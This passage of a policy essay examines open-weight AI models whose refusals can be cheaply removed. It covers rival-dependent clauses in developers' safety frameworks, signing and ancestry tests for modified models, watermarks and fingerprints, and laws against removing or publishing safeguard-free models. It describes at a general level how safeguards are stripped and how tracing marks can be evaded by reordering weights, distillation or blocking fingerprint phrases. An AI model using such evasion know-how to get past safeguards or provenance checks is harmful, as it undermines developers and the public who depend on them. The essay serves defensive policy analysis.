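DeepSeek adopted a policy on 3 December 2026 that could make each open-weight release easier to justify than the last. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the company will approve open-weight releases separately from hosted ones, and will compare each candidate with leading closed models and with the strongest model that anyone can download at the time. Separate approval is an improvement, since the two kinds of release carry different risks. But the strongest downloadable model will keep getting stronger, and if DeepSeek approved every model that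 exceeded it only slightly, each release would raise the baseline for the next.

A fixed baseline would reveal the accumulated rise in risk. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. Developers' policies are inconsistent about which they use. *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Google, Meta and OpenAI, objects that a fixed baseline could hold back careful developers while others carry on. A fixed baseline also takes no account of changes in the threat that are unrelated to AI. These are good reasons not to hold one company responsible for the whole rise since 2023. A regulator could still use a fixed baseline to decide when the total risk has become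 too high, and then tighten the rules for everyone.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Several leading developers' safety policies include a version of the weakest-link argument. Thirteen organisations had published such policies by October 2025, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, is the clearest example of a policy that takes rivals into account. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May 2026 that it still based its approach to the most serious risks on this framework. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also consider rivals, and Anthropic's previous policy had an explicit clause about lowering safeguards.

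| Policy | What can justify weaker safeguards or accepting more risk | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a model with dangerous capabilities and no comparable safeguards | OpenAI must confirm this rigorously, find no meaningful rise in overall risk, announce the change and stay more protective than the rival |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | A rival passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic must acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
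| Google, April 2026 | Similarly capable public models have few safeguards | Google weighs this with other factors, such as how well its own safeguards work |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Rivals' models already pose much of a high overall risk | Anthropic must explain how it compares with rivals; its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve if this plays a major role |

Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. It now argues that if careful companies paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, but GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points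 out that the change did not lower any safeguard already in place.

Most of the models these policies cover are hosted, so companies still control their safeguards. An unprotected open release can give other companies a reason to weaken those safeguards, a harm the cost model leaves out. Protecting an open model removes that reason, which has some value even if attackers have another way to get what they want.

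A company that wants to use such a clause has to establish how capable the rival's model is, how good its safeguards are, and whether relaxing its own would increase the total risk. Open weights make the first two easier to check, because anyone can test the model. The effect on total risk is much harder to judge, and a company under commercial pressure has an incentive to call it small. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers.

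Comparisons with rivals can also raise standards. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that is significantly better than its own and costs about the same or less to implement. If other companies made the same promise, one developer's cheap and durable safeguard could spread to the rest.

### Who would have to take part

A safeguard against a particular harm needs to be adopted by every developer whose open model can give serious help with that harm, and there may be few such developers. Hedlin names GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8 among the most capable open-weight models. They come from four Chinese companies. Meta has said it will publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which would bring the number of companies to five.

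Getting even five companies to adopt a durable safeguard would be difficult. If each had an independent 90% chance of adopting one, the chance that all five would do so is 59%. With ten companies, it is 35%. The decisions aren't independent, though, because the Chinese government could require four of the five companies to adopt a safeguard at the same time. China's position therefore matters most, followed by that of the United States.

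China has not settled its position on open-weight models. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for both encouraging open source and ensuring "security and controllability". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, sees this as a long-standing insistence on having both, with the balance still undecided. Shen (2026), in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reports that policy analysts had warned that month that a change in regulation might be imminent. Chinese developers have taken some steps themselves, including Z.ai's delay, Moonshot's removal of hacking data and DeepSeek's new approval process.

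Any requirement that developers use safeguards would have to specify how durable those safeguards must be. Safeguards like GLM-5.3's, which lasted only days, would barely hinder attackers even if every developer adopted them.

The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from certain duties unless they pose systemic risk, according to The Next Web's *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. This gives developers who want European customers a reason to comply, but others could publish elsewhere, and anyone in Europe could still download the weights. Export controls have a similar limit. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that they can still work, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control once they publish.

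Companies can also set binding rules for themselves. Zuckerberg says Meta's independent board will have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether models meet them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). That might hold Meta to its own standards, but it puts no pressure on other developers.

Ash, Birch and Cedar could each promise to add a safeguard by a certain date if the other two do the same, so that none of them bears the cost alone. Outsiders could check compliance by attacking the published models. Such an agreement works if each company cares more about preventing harm than about saving the cost of its safeguard. If Cedar would rather attract customers who dislike refusals, it will stay out. A government could compel it to join, or researchers could develop a safeguard so cheap and unobtrusive that Cedar would lose no customers by using it.

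## Detecting and tracing modified models instead

A developer who can't stop people from removing a safeguard, and can't persuade every rival to add one, may still be able to make modified models easier to recognise. This aim has two parts. Tamper evidence is the ability to tell that somebody has modified a model, much as a broken seal shows that somebody has opened a medicine bottle. Attribution is the ability to trace a modified model, or its output, to the original model or to whoever modified it.

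The comparison with a bottle's seal is imperfect, because a buyer wants an unopened bottle, while someone who downloads an uncensored model wants the modified version. Evidence of tampering is therefore useful mainly to hosting platforms, developers, the police and people who want the genuine model. They need different things to check a model, depending on what they want to know.

| Question | Method | What the checker needs |
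|---|---|---|
| Is this file the original? | Digital signature | The files, the signature and the developer's public key |
| Which model does this one descend from? | Comparison of weights | The weights of both models |
| Which model is behind this service? | Tests of its answers | Access to the service, and often the developer's records |
| Which model wrote this text? | Watermark | The text, and usually a private copy of the original model |
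| Who modified the model? | A different mark in each recipient's copy | The modified weights and a list of recipients |

### Signing the original files

A digital signature lets a user check that a file is exactly the one the developer published. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard for signing AI models, which works roughly like this:

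1. The developer runs each of the model's files through a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string. Changing a single weight produces a completely different string.
2. The developer lists the strings in one document and signs it with a private key, a secret number that only the developer holds.
3. The user downloads the files, recalculates the strings and compares them with the list.
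4. The user checks the signature with the developer's public key, which works only if the matching private key produced the signature.

Two different files practically never produce the same string, so the check almost never mistakes one file for another. But any change makes a file fail, whether the copy has been uncensored, adapted by a hospital to its own records, or compressed by a hobbyist to fit on a laptop. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) examines this problem for compressed models, which many people run instead of the originals.

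Someone who uploads a modified model can also leave out the signature. A missing signature would look suspicious only if most models were signed, and signing is still at an early stage. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, and Google's Kaggle platform has adopted the same standard, according to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025). But *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) notes that users still have to arrange the signature check themselves when they download a model.

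Signing mainly protects people who want the genuine model. *Position* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) warns that an attacker could replace a model with malware, a swap that a signature would expose. A signature would not have helped the people who downloaded malware labelled as "uncensored" models, because they weren't looking for a developer's official version.

A valid signature also doesn't show how the developer trained the model. Casper and colleagues describe cryptographic proofs that could show, for instance, that a developer had left certain harmful data out of training. Producing such a proof for a model with billions of parameters currently takes far too much computing.

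### Tracing ancestry from the weights

Before training, the developer sets a model's weights to random numbers. Training changes the weights but leaves traces of that random start, and fine-tuned versions of the model keep them. Two models with the same origin therefore resemble each other in ways that separately trained models don't, even ones trained on the same data.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turned this into a statistical test. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of units, small calculations whose order is arbitrary. If two models started from different random numbers, the seventeenth unit in one has no connection to the seventeenth unit in the other. The test pairs the units of the two models by similarity and measures how closely the pairs follow the original order. For unrelated models every order is equally likely,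 so the checker can calculate exactly how likely a match that close would be by chance.

Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 models of the same design, which made 210 pairs. The test identified all 69 related pairs, and the matches were far too strong to be plausibly due to chance. One of the related models had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train its ancestor, Llama 2. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, descended from Llama 2.

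Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can reorder its units without changing its answers, which defeats this version of the test. Zhu and colleagues built a second version, based on two sets of weights in each layer whose orders must match for the model to work. It recognised every related pair they tried, even after they retrained individual layers from scratch. Its results for 141 unrelated pairs looked like chance, as they should, but the second version can't guarantee an exact error rate.

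These tests need both models' full weights, which is a lot to download for a platform with millions of models. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) instead samples 100 to 300 MB from a model whose files might total 15 GB. It compares the sample with those of 37 well-known base models, taking about two minutes per model. In a trial on real models, it found the right parent for all 13 descendants and made no false matches among 107 unrelated pairs. The descendants included fine-tuned models and one merged model, made by combining the weights of several others. Compression had little effect on the comparison. A version of Mistral-7B stored at about four bits per weight had a similarity of 0.998 to the original and 0.003 to an unrelated model of the same shape.

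The samples can even reveal the recipe for a merged model. Most merging methods take something close to a weighted average, and the tool samples the same positions in every model, so the merged sample y is approximately a weighted average of the parents' samples:

y ≈ α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + α₃x₃, where α₁ + α₂ + α₃ = 1

Solving for the α values gives each parent's share. For Monarch-7B, whose creator had published shares of 36%, 34% and 30%, Bin Adil and Aamir recovered 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%. Casper and colleagues had listed mixed ancestry as an unsolved problem. This method solves part of it, but whoever runs the check has to supply a list of possible parents, and the tool's confidence score for Monarch-7B was too low to certify it as a merge.

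### The danger of false accusations

Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation the worst mistake such a tool can make. In July 2025, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between certain patterns in Huawei's Pangu model and in one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's. The correlation was hard to interpret until people could compare it with those for unrelated models, which ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7.

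No false matches in 107 comparisons is a good result, but a tool with a 1% false-match rate would still have about a one-in-three chance of getting it. At that rate, comparing each of the about 2.9 million models on Hugging Face with just one unrelated model would produce about 29,000 false matches.

The exact test by Zhu and colleagues avoids this problem because the checker can choose the error rate. Comparing 2.9 million models with 37 base models takes about 107 million comparisons. If the checker accepts only matches that would arise by chance less than once in a trillion comparisons, the chance of any false match in the whole search is about one in 10,000. A platform could therefore use the quick tool to find suspected matches and the exact test to confirm them, at least for models of the same design.

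The workload of checking new models is manageable. Casper and colleagues expect that a platform may receive thousands of uploads a day. If each check takes two minutes, 5,000 uploads a day would keep about seven computers running around the clock.

Comparing weights can still miss some related models. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that heavy fine-tuning weakens some of the measures, although the fingerprint it proposes gave a near-perfect match on every fine-tuned model tested. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool found no match for a model whose creators had expanded it from 32 layers to 48. Comparing weights also cannot detect distillation, in which someone trains a separate model to imitate the original's answers, because the separate model starts from its own random weights.

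A match also doesn't show that anyone has removed a safeguard. A medical version of GLM-5.3 and an uncensored one would both match GLM-5.3. To tell them apart, the platform would have to send harmful requests to each and see whether it refuses.

### Tracing a model from its answers

A company that sells access to an uncensored model may not reveal which model it uses. Outsiders can't inspect the weights on the company's computers, so they can only ask the model questions and study its answers.

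Similar answers are weak evidence that two models share an ancestor. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found that separately trained models with similar training data can behave more alike than a model and its own descendant. They looked instead for traces of the order in which the original model was trained on its data. Models predict examples from late in training slightly better than early ones. Developers normally shuffle the data at random, so if a suspect model also predicts the original's later examples better, by more than chance could explain, it must have inherited that pattern from the original.

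Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 fine-tuned descendants of two families of open models. For all but six, the probability of getting such a strong result by chance was at most about one in 100 million. The three models with the weakest evidence had all become much worse at predicting ordinary text, so the modifications had lost much of the original's quality. The test also works when the service returns text without the underlying probabilities. But the checker needs to know the order of the training data, which few developers publish. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose the order for just part of the data, such as its Wikipedia articles.

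A developer can also plant a fingerprint before release by training the model to give an unusual reply to a secret phrase. In *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), most models kept such fingerprints after fine-tuning on two other datasets, and the fingerprints survived compression too. However, the developer may have to reveal the phrase to prove that a model is a copy, and anyone running a copy can then block the phrase.

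*Stemma* (2026) builds a fingerprint from a model's answers to 40 ordinary test questions, so the developer doesn't need to plant anything. Its benchmark includes distilled models, which can't be traced by comparing weights. It also includes similar models with separate origins, which could produce false matches.

### Watermarks in the text

After an attack, investigators may have only the attacker's messages, and a text watermark could help them identify the model that wrote them. The watermark makes the model slightly favour certain words, in a pattern that readers don't notice but a detector can measure. Companies that host models can add this pattern as the model chooses each word. Someone running an open-weight model could turn that step off, so the developer has to build the pattern into the weights.

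Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, do this by changing only the model's last layer, which turns its internal activity into a score for each possible next word. The developer publishes the changed model and keeps the original private. To check a text of T tokens, the developer compares how likely each token is under the two models:

score = (1/T) × Σ log(probability in the published model / probability in the private model)

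A high score means the text fits the published model better than the private one. The method can't protect a model whose original weights are already public. The developer also has to run the detector, because anyone with both versions could work out the watermark and subtract it.

Watermarks survive compression well but often fade when someone fine-tunes the model. The figures in this table come from different models and texts, so they are only roughly comparable.

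| Watermark | Change to the model | Share of the model's texts detected | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenStamp | None | At least 99% | 1% |
| OpenStamp | Compression to 4 bits | 100% | 1% |
| OpenStamp | Fine-tuning on instructions, tested on news text | 100% | 1% |
| OpenStamp | Fine-tuning on instructions, tested on answers to instructions | 70% | 1% |
| Standard method in Scharff and colleagues | Fine-tuning on a subject, tested on that subject | 15–25%, down from about 98% | 1% |
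| OpenMarkX | 300 fine-tuning steps | 70% | 5% |
| OpenMarkX | 1,500 fine-tuning steps | 37% | 5% |

The fifth row comes from *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026), and the last two come from *OpenMarkX* (2025), whose watermark still outlasted the others in the same test. Scharff and colleagues were mainly concerned with merging, which removes watermarks even when nobody intends it to. People have shared more than 40,000 merged models on Hugging Face. Scharff and colleagues simulated a merge at every training step and adjusted the model so that the watermark would survive it. With one common merging method, this raised detection by 25 percentage points on average.

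Even a 1% false positive rate is too high for judging single messages. If 100 of 10,000 messages come from a watermarked model and the detector catches 70% of them, it would flag 70 messages correctly and 99 wrongly. Investigators would need many messages from the same source, or other evidence pointing to the same model.

Kuditipudi and colleagues also tried to trace text to a model without a watermark, using the order in which the model saw its training data. One method needed several hundred thousand tokens of text, far more than most attackers would leave behind. Another could work with a few hundred tokens, but it required retraining parts of the original model. In tests on very small models, it stopped working after substantial fine-tuning.

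### Finding the person responsible

Knowing which model a modified version came from isn't enough to identify who modified it. If investigators establish that a criminal used a version of GLM-5.3, the suspects include everyone who has downloaded GLM-5.3 or received a copy from someone else.

A developer could narrow the search by giving each recipient a slightly different copy. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) tested a hidden pattern in the weights with a separate key for each user. After compression, the detector found every mark, except in one small model at the strongest setting, where it found 84%. The study also considered users averaging their copies to blur the marks. For text watermarks, *MarkTune* (2025) found that its detector rarely mistook one key for another, with an error rate close to the false positive rate it was set to allow.

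Marking each copy differently makes sense during a staged release, when a developer gives the weights to a few partners first. If a copy leaked, the mark would show which partner had received it, but not whether that partner had shared it or someone had stolen it. Separate marks are much less useful after a public release, because people can download a model anonymously and pass it on.

Identifying a person therefore usually depends on ordinary evidence, such as account records, payments or a seized computer. Some uploaders might identify themselves by signing their modified models, but people with something to hide have no reason to.

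### What tracing could achieve

Platforms could use ancestry tests to find modified models whose uploaders conceal where they came from. Bin Adil and Aamir cite research showing that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face have no listed parent. But thousands of uncensored copies are openly labelled as such and remain online, so finding them is not the main obstacle at present. If platforms started removing these copies consistently, uploaders would stop labelling them, and ancestry tests would become more important.

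Tracing could also help developers enforce their licences. Meta, for instance, requires products that use Llama 3 to display "Built with Meta Llama 3". A developer who suspects that a service uses its model without permission could test the service's answers and use the result as evidence in court.

After a serious incident, police who seized a computer could compare the weights on it with those of known models. If they had only text, a watermark might help identify the model. Such investigations would also show how much harm open-weight models cause. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that even a test that needs a lot of text could be used to estimate what share of the posts on a social media platform came from a particular model.

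Tracing might deter some people from publishing uncensored copies. Their decision depends roughly on the chance of being identified multiplied by the penalty. A hobbyist with a pseudonym may think both are low, and many hobbyists openly say which model they modified, so an ancestry test adds little. A company that sells access to an uncensored model has more to lose because it has customers, a bank account and a name, though how much it could lose depends on the law.

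Detection and tracing don't affect someone who removes a safeguard at home and keeps the result private, because that person uploads nothing for a platform to find and runs no service for a developer to query. A group planning a biological attack might well work this way. In the cost model, tracing doesn't change the cost of removing a safeguard (C), though it may slightly raise the cost of getting an uncensored copy (R) if it leads to takedowns. Tracing is therefore a poor substitute for a safeguard against the most dangerous misuse.

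### Whether a mark must survive tampering too

A watermark or planted fingerprint is in the weights, like a safeguard, and anyone who has the weights can change them. If developers can't make refusals that last, it isn't obvious that they can make lasting marks. Protecting the mark with another layer of tamper resistance doesn't solve the problem, because that layer would also have to withstand changes to the weights.

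The results for watermarks largely support this objection. A few hundred steps of ordinary fine-tuning can weaken them, usually without anyone trying to remove them. Scharff and colleagues' training method also resembles TAR, which trained models against simulated attacks but failed against others. A watermark trained to survive merging could have the same weakness.

But removing a secret watermark is harder than removing refusals in one respect. People can tell at once whether they have removed refusals by seeing if the model answers, but they need access to the detector to tell whether a watermark has gone. A developer who offers the detector as a public service gives up part of this advantage, since people can keep changing the model until the detector no longer recognises its text. Crude removal can also ruin the model. When Bakshi and colleagues replaced the watermarked last layer and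 retrained it on 800 million tokens, the model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was still 352, compared with 15 before.

A mark can also be useful without surviving every attempt to remove it. Suppose 100 people each try to modify a model, and a safeguard has a 70% chance of stopping each one. About 30 will succeed, and if one of them shares a copy, everyone else can use it. If a mark instead survives in 70% of 100 modified copies, the developer can still trace about 70 of them. That could be enough to enforce a licence or to make publishers worry about being caught. It is less useful for takedowns, because novices can download any of the 30 or so copies that the developer can't trace.

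Today's tests may also overstate how long marks will last. Most people who modify models have no reason to remove a mark, because nothing happens to them if it stays. If platforms or courts began to rely on marks, somebody would probably publish a tool for removing them, as people did for refusals. A mark therefore needs a requirement as precise as a safeguard's, and that requirement must also include a maximum rate of false accusations.

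Ancestry tests based on ordinary weights avoid much of the problem because they don't rely on an added mark. They look for traces throughout the weights that give the model its abilities, so the traces are hard to erase without damaging the model or paying for a great deal of training. One of Zhu and colleagues' related models had received 750 billion tokens of further training, and its ancestry was still unmistakable. That is about 2,500 times as much text as O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their filtered models, which were about the same size. Training a model of 7 billion parameters takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. At the chip speed and the $4 hourly price used earlier, that much training would cost nearly $90,000, whereas removing the refusals of a model that size costs a few dollars.

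That comparison favours ancestry tests, because the extra training was meant to improve the model, not to disguise it. Reordering the units takes almost no effort and defeats the first test by Zhu and colleagues. Their second test still works after reordering, but Bin Adil and Aamir cite research that defeated other fingerprints once thought robust. Distillation evades every comparison of weights, though it requires training another model. Ancestry tests are therefore most reliable when the checker has both sets of weights and the person who modified the model hasn't tried hard to hide its origin. Most copies that people publish openly meet both conditions.

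Most of these tests also require very little preparation from the developer. A developer can sign the files at release and keep a private record of the order of the training data. Comparing weights requires no preparation. A text watermark takes more planning, because the developer has to add it before publishing any version of the weights, including the base checkpoint. Few developers seem to have started preparing. Casper and colleagues found no mention of any method of tracing the models for safety purposes in the technical reports for 16 prominent open-weight models.

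## Making removal of safeguards a legal line

Tracing the person who published an uncensored copy achieves little if that person broke no law. A legislature could change that by banning the deliberate removal of a model's safeguards and the distribution of the result, however easy the removal was. The safeguard would then mark a legal boundary that anyone could cross, but only on purpose. It would still need some durability, but it could be far less durable than a safeguard meant to delay attackers or to make removal cost more than their alternatives.

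### Removing, publishing, hosting and using

A rule could target four different acts, and they differ in how easily the authorities could find out about them.

| Act | Who does it | How visible it is | Who has a good reason to do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a safeguard | Researchers, hobbyists, companies, criminals | Usually invisible | Safety testers, people whose legitimate requests the model refuses |
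| Publishing the result | Roughly a thousand accounts on Hugging Face | Open to anyone who looks | Researchers who want others to check their work |
| Hosting it | Download platforms, and companies that run the model for customers | Open, with a known business behind it | Companies serving security testers |
| Using it | Anyone | Visible mainly when harm follows | Security teams, novelists, medical staff |

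Most harmful uses of AI models are already crimes. Breaking into a hospital's computers is illegal whether or not the intruder used a model, so a ban on using models whose safeguards have been removed would mainly affect people who had harmed nobody. A ban on removing safeguards would be hard to enforce because people can do it at home, and those who reported doing it would mostly be researchers.

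Publishing a model with its safeguards removed is a better legal target than removing them privately. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that this differs from distributing the results to everyone. The cost model supports this distinction, because private removal gives the model's help only to the person who did it, while publishing the result lowers the price (R) for every later user.

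Hosting includes running a model as a paid service as well as storing files for download. Abliteration, a start-up based in Palo Alto, California, sells access to its uncensored version of GLM-5.3 (Wright, 2026, *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*). An American court could therefore reach it easily. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* recommends legal obligations for such companies as well as developers.

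### How the law protects weak locks

Under American copyright law, the weakness of a digital lock is no defence for breaking it. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, passed in 1998, forbids people to circumvent a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. A measure does this if, in the ordinary course of its operation, it requires people to use information or a process authorised by the copyright owner to gain access.

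Film studios tested the definition in 2000, when they sued the publisher of the hacker magazine *2600* over DeCSS, a program that unscrambled DVDs. The defendants argued that the scrambling could not "effectively" control access because it relied on a weak 40-bit key, which programmers had already broken. The judge rejected this argument because it would limit the law to unbreakable protections, which don't need its help. He ordered the defendants to stop posting the program, and an appeals court upheld the order in 2001.

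Courts have also set limits. The printer maker Lexmark used a chip to stop its printers from working with other companies' toner cartridges, and sued a firm that sold chips that bypassed it. In 2004 an appeals court found that Lexmark's chip did not control access to the printer's software, because anyone who bought a printer could read the software directly from its memory. The court compared this to a house with a lock on the back door but not on the front.

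If a developer publishes a base checkpoint alongside a model trained to refuse, a user can train the base checkpoint to follow instructions without removing any safeguards, so a rule against removal would not apply to that user. A developer who wants legal protection for its safeguards should withhold the base checkpoint or make sure it lacks the dangerous knowledge too.

Another appeals court decided in 2004 that section 1201 did not apply to a universal garage door remote, because the access it gave had no reasonable relationship to copyright infringement. Courts have since disagreed about whether the statute requires that relationship. A legislature writing a rule for AI would face the same choice. It could forbid removing any safeguard, or only those against particular serious harms.

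Section 1201 probably doesn't forbid removing refusals from open-weight models. A refusal limits what a model will write, and the person removing it already has full access to the weights. It is also unsettled whether copyright protects weights. The statute is more useful as a template because it distinguishes breaking a lock from supplying tools to break it. Congress banned both for locks that control access, but banned only the tools for locks that just prevent copying. A legislature could similarly allow people to remove safeguards privately but forbid them to publish the modified model.

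Penalties under section 1201 also depend on motive. In a civil case, a court can award between $200 and $2,500 for each violation. Only someone who acted wilfully and for profit can go to prison, for up to five years on a first offence.

Legal consequences raise the price of an act without making it technically harder. If q is the chance of punishment and F is the size of the penalty, someone who wants to remove a safeguard and publish the result faces an expected cost of:

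C + q × F

The law adds most to the costs of businesses and almost nothing to those of the most dangerous attackers. Suppose removing the safeguards costs $1,200. A hobbyist with a 1% chance of a $2,500 fine faces an expected cost of $1,225, so the law hardly changes the decision. A company with a 50% chance of a $500,000 fine faces an expected cost of $251,200. Someone planning a mass killing will ignore the fine.

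### Surviving ordinary fine-tuning

Removing safeguards is a useful legal line only if people are unlikely to cross it by accident. If fine-tuning a model on medical notes can remove its refusals, a hospital could cross the line without knowing. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites research in which training on harmless data weakened a model's safeguards.

Suppose n people fine-tune a model for ordinary purposes, and d people remove its safeguard on purpose. If ordinary fine-tuning destroys the safeguard with probability f, the share of unsafeguarded models that somebody made deliberately is:

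d / (d + n × f)

The following table assumes 10,000 ordinary users and 100 deliberate removers.

| Chance that ordinary fine-tuning removes the safeguard | Accidental removals | Share of removals that were deliberate |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3,000 | 3% |
| 1% | 100 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 91% |
| 0.05% | 5 | 95% |

If ordinary fine-tuning accidentally removes a safeguard 30% of the time, a missing safeguard is almost no evidence of intent. It is strong evidence only if such accidents are very rare, which is difficult to prove. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.05%, a developer would need to see the safeguard survive about 6,000 ordinary fine-tuning runs without a single failure.

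Prosecutors would usually have other evidence, such as a model's label or the records of a removal tool, so a law could require proof of intent, as most criminal laws do. That would protect the hospital from conviction but not from investigation, and companies might avoid fine-tuning open models because they fear being investigated. A safeguard that fine-tuning rarely removes by accident would reduce that fear.

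A safeguard that cost $5 to remove deliberately would be durable enough to serve as a legal line if harmless fine-tuning, compression and merging nearly always left it in place. Developers seldom aim for this kind of durability, because most durability research concerns deliberate attacks.

Filtered models survived fine-tuning on ordinary text, but filtering makes the legal boundary harder to draw. Removal of refusals is easier to define in law because a tester can see the model start answering harmful requests, although ordinary fine-tuning is also more likely to damage refusals. A filtered model has no refusal to remove, so an attacker has to teach it virology. A vaccine laboratory might do the same for good reasons, so a rule against "removal" would either cover legitimate scientific training or depend entirely on what the person intended.

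Legislators could reduce the problem by protecting people who check their models. Before publishing a modified model, a company would test it on a standard set of harmful requests and compare its refusal rate with the original's. If the rate was below a set level, the company would retrain the model to refuse and test it again. Anyone who did this in good faith would be safe from prosecution even if the test missed something. The original model's developer could make this easy by publishing the test and the retraining data with the weights.

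### What existing rules cover

As of December 2026, several rules came close to this proposal, but they mostly targeted something other than the removal itself.

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, and someone who modifies another company's model can become a provider. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this happens only in exceptional cases, when the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The law firm Freshfields says the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. If the modifier can't estimate the original's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other models.

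Removing refusals uses far less computing than either threshold. Anthropic used about 2,200 chip-hours to remove them from GLM-5.3. At the chip speed used earlier, that is about 3.2 × 10²¹ operations, roughly a thousandth of the higher threshold and a tenth of the lower one. Reaching the higher threshold at the same price per chip-hour would cost about $4.6 million. Someone could therefore become a provider by giving a model a lot of harmless extra training, but not by cheaply removing all its refusals. The Commission could correct this by counting removal as a significant change in systemic risk, however much computing it took.

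A more direct EU rule took effect on 2 December 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) announced a ban on AI-generated sexual or intimate content made without consent and on child sexual abuse material. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) quotes the provisions, which cover placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service and using it. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

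*EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the ban prohibits providers from putting a system on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards against such material. A company that removed those safeguards from an image generator and then sold it would therefore break the law. So would a company that had never added them, because the ban applies to supplying an unsafe system. The ban also covers only certain sexual material, not weapons or hacking.

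California's AI Transparency Act, as enacted in 2024, comes closest to a rule about removing a feature. It requires large providers of systems that generate images, video or audio to include hidden marks showing that AI made the content. If a provider licenses its system to another company and learns that the company has disabled the marking, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the company must then stop using the system.

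Such a duty suits a provider that knows its customers, but an open-weight developer usually doesn't know who has its model, and common open-source licences don't let it withdraw permission from someone who has kept to the terms. Slater (2026) argues in *Supporting Openness & Safety* that policy proposals too often assume one company controls a product's distribution and everything that happens afterwards. He describes how open-source developers persuaded California lawmakers to change several such proposals without abandoning the safety goals.

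The British government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, had a narrower target. It proposed up to five years in prison for making, adapting, possessing or supplying an image generator made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images. The offence would cover removing a model's safeguards, publishing the result and possessing it privately, but only if the model was made or adapted for that purpose. A general-purpose model without refusals would probably fall outside it. The government later proposed letting authorised testers check whether models can produce such images, since testing would otherwise risk breaking the law.

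The United States has no comparable federal rule for safeguards in general. A September report in the Taiwanese press, 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), notes that no federal policy requires developers to build particular safeguards into their models. The Trump administration's voluntary scheme for safety checks before release doesn't cover open-source models.

Private rules vary even more. Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 3.2 forbids users from intentionally removing the model's safety measures. Other developers use standard open-source licences that let anyone modify and redistribute a model, such as the MIT licence for DeepSeek R1 and Apache 2.0 for gpt-oss. Only the developer can enforce a licence, and the large number of uncensored Llama models suggests that Meta rarely tries.

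Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. As Stokel-Walker points out, someone can remove a model's safeguards without designing it for any of these purposes. According to *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a summary by ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, uploaders must also take steps beforehand to reduce the risk of people misusing their content to generate harmful material.

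The version of GLM-5.3 that Hugging Face removed in October had "abliterated for offensive cyber" in its name. The same uploader still offers another version without refusals, though users must accept conditions before downloading it. Hugging Face didn't tell Stokel-Walker why it had treated the two differently. If it removed the first because of its name, an uploader could comply by choosing a name that doesn't mention offensive use.

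| Rule | What it targets | Does removing refusals break it? |
|---|---|---|
| EU rule on modified models | Modifications that use a lot of computing | No, at present costs |
| EU nudification ban | Supplying or using systems that make certain sexual material | Only if the system makes that material |
| California's AI Transparency Act, as enacted | Disabling the marks on AI-made content | No |
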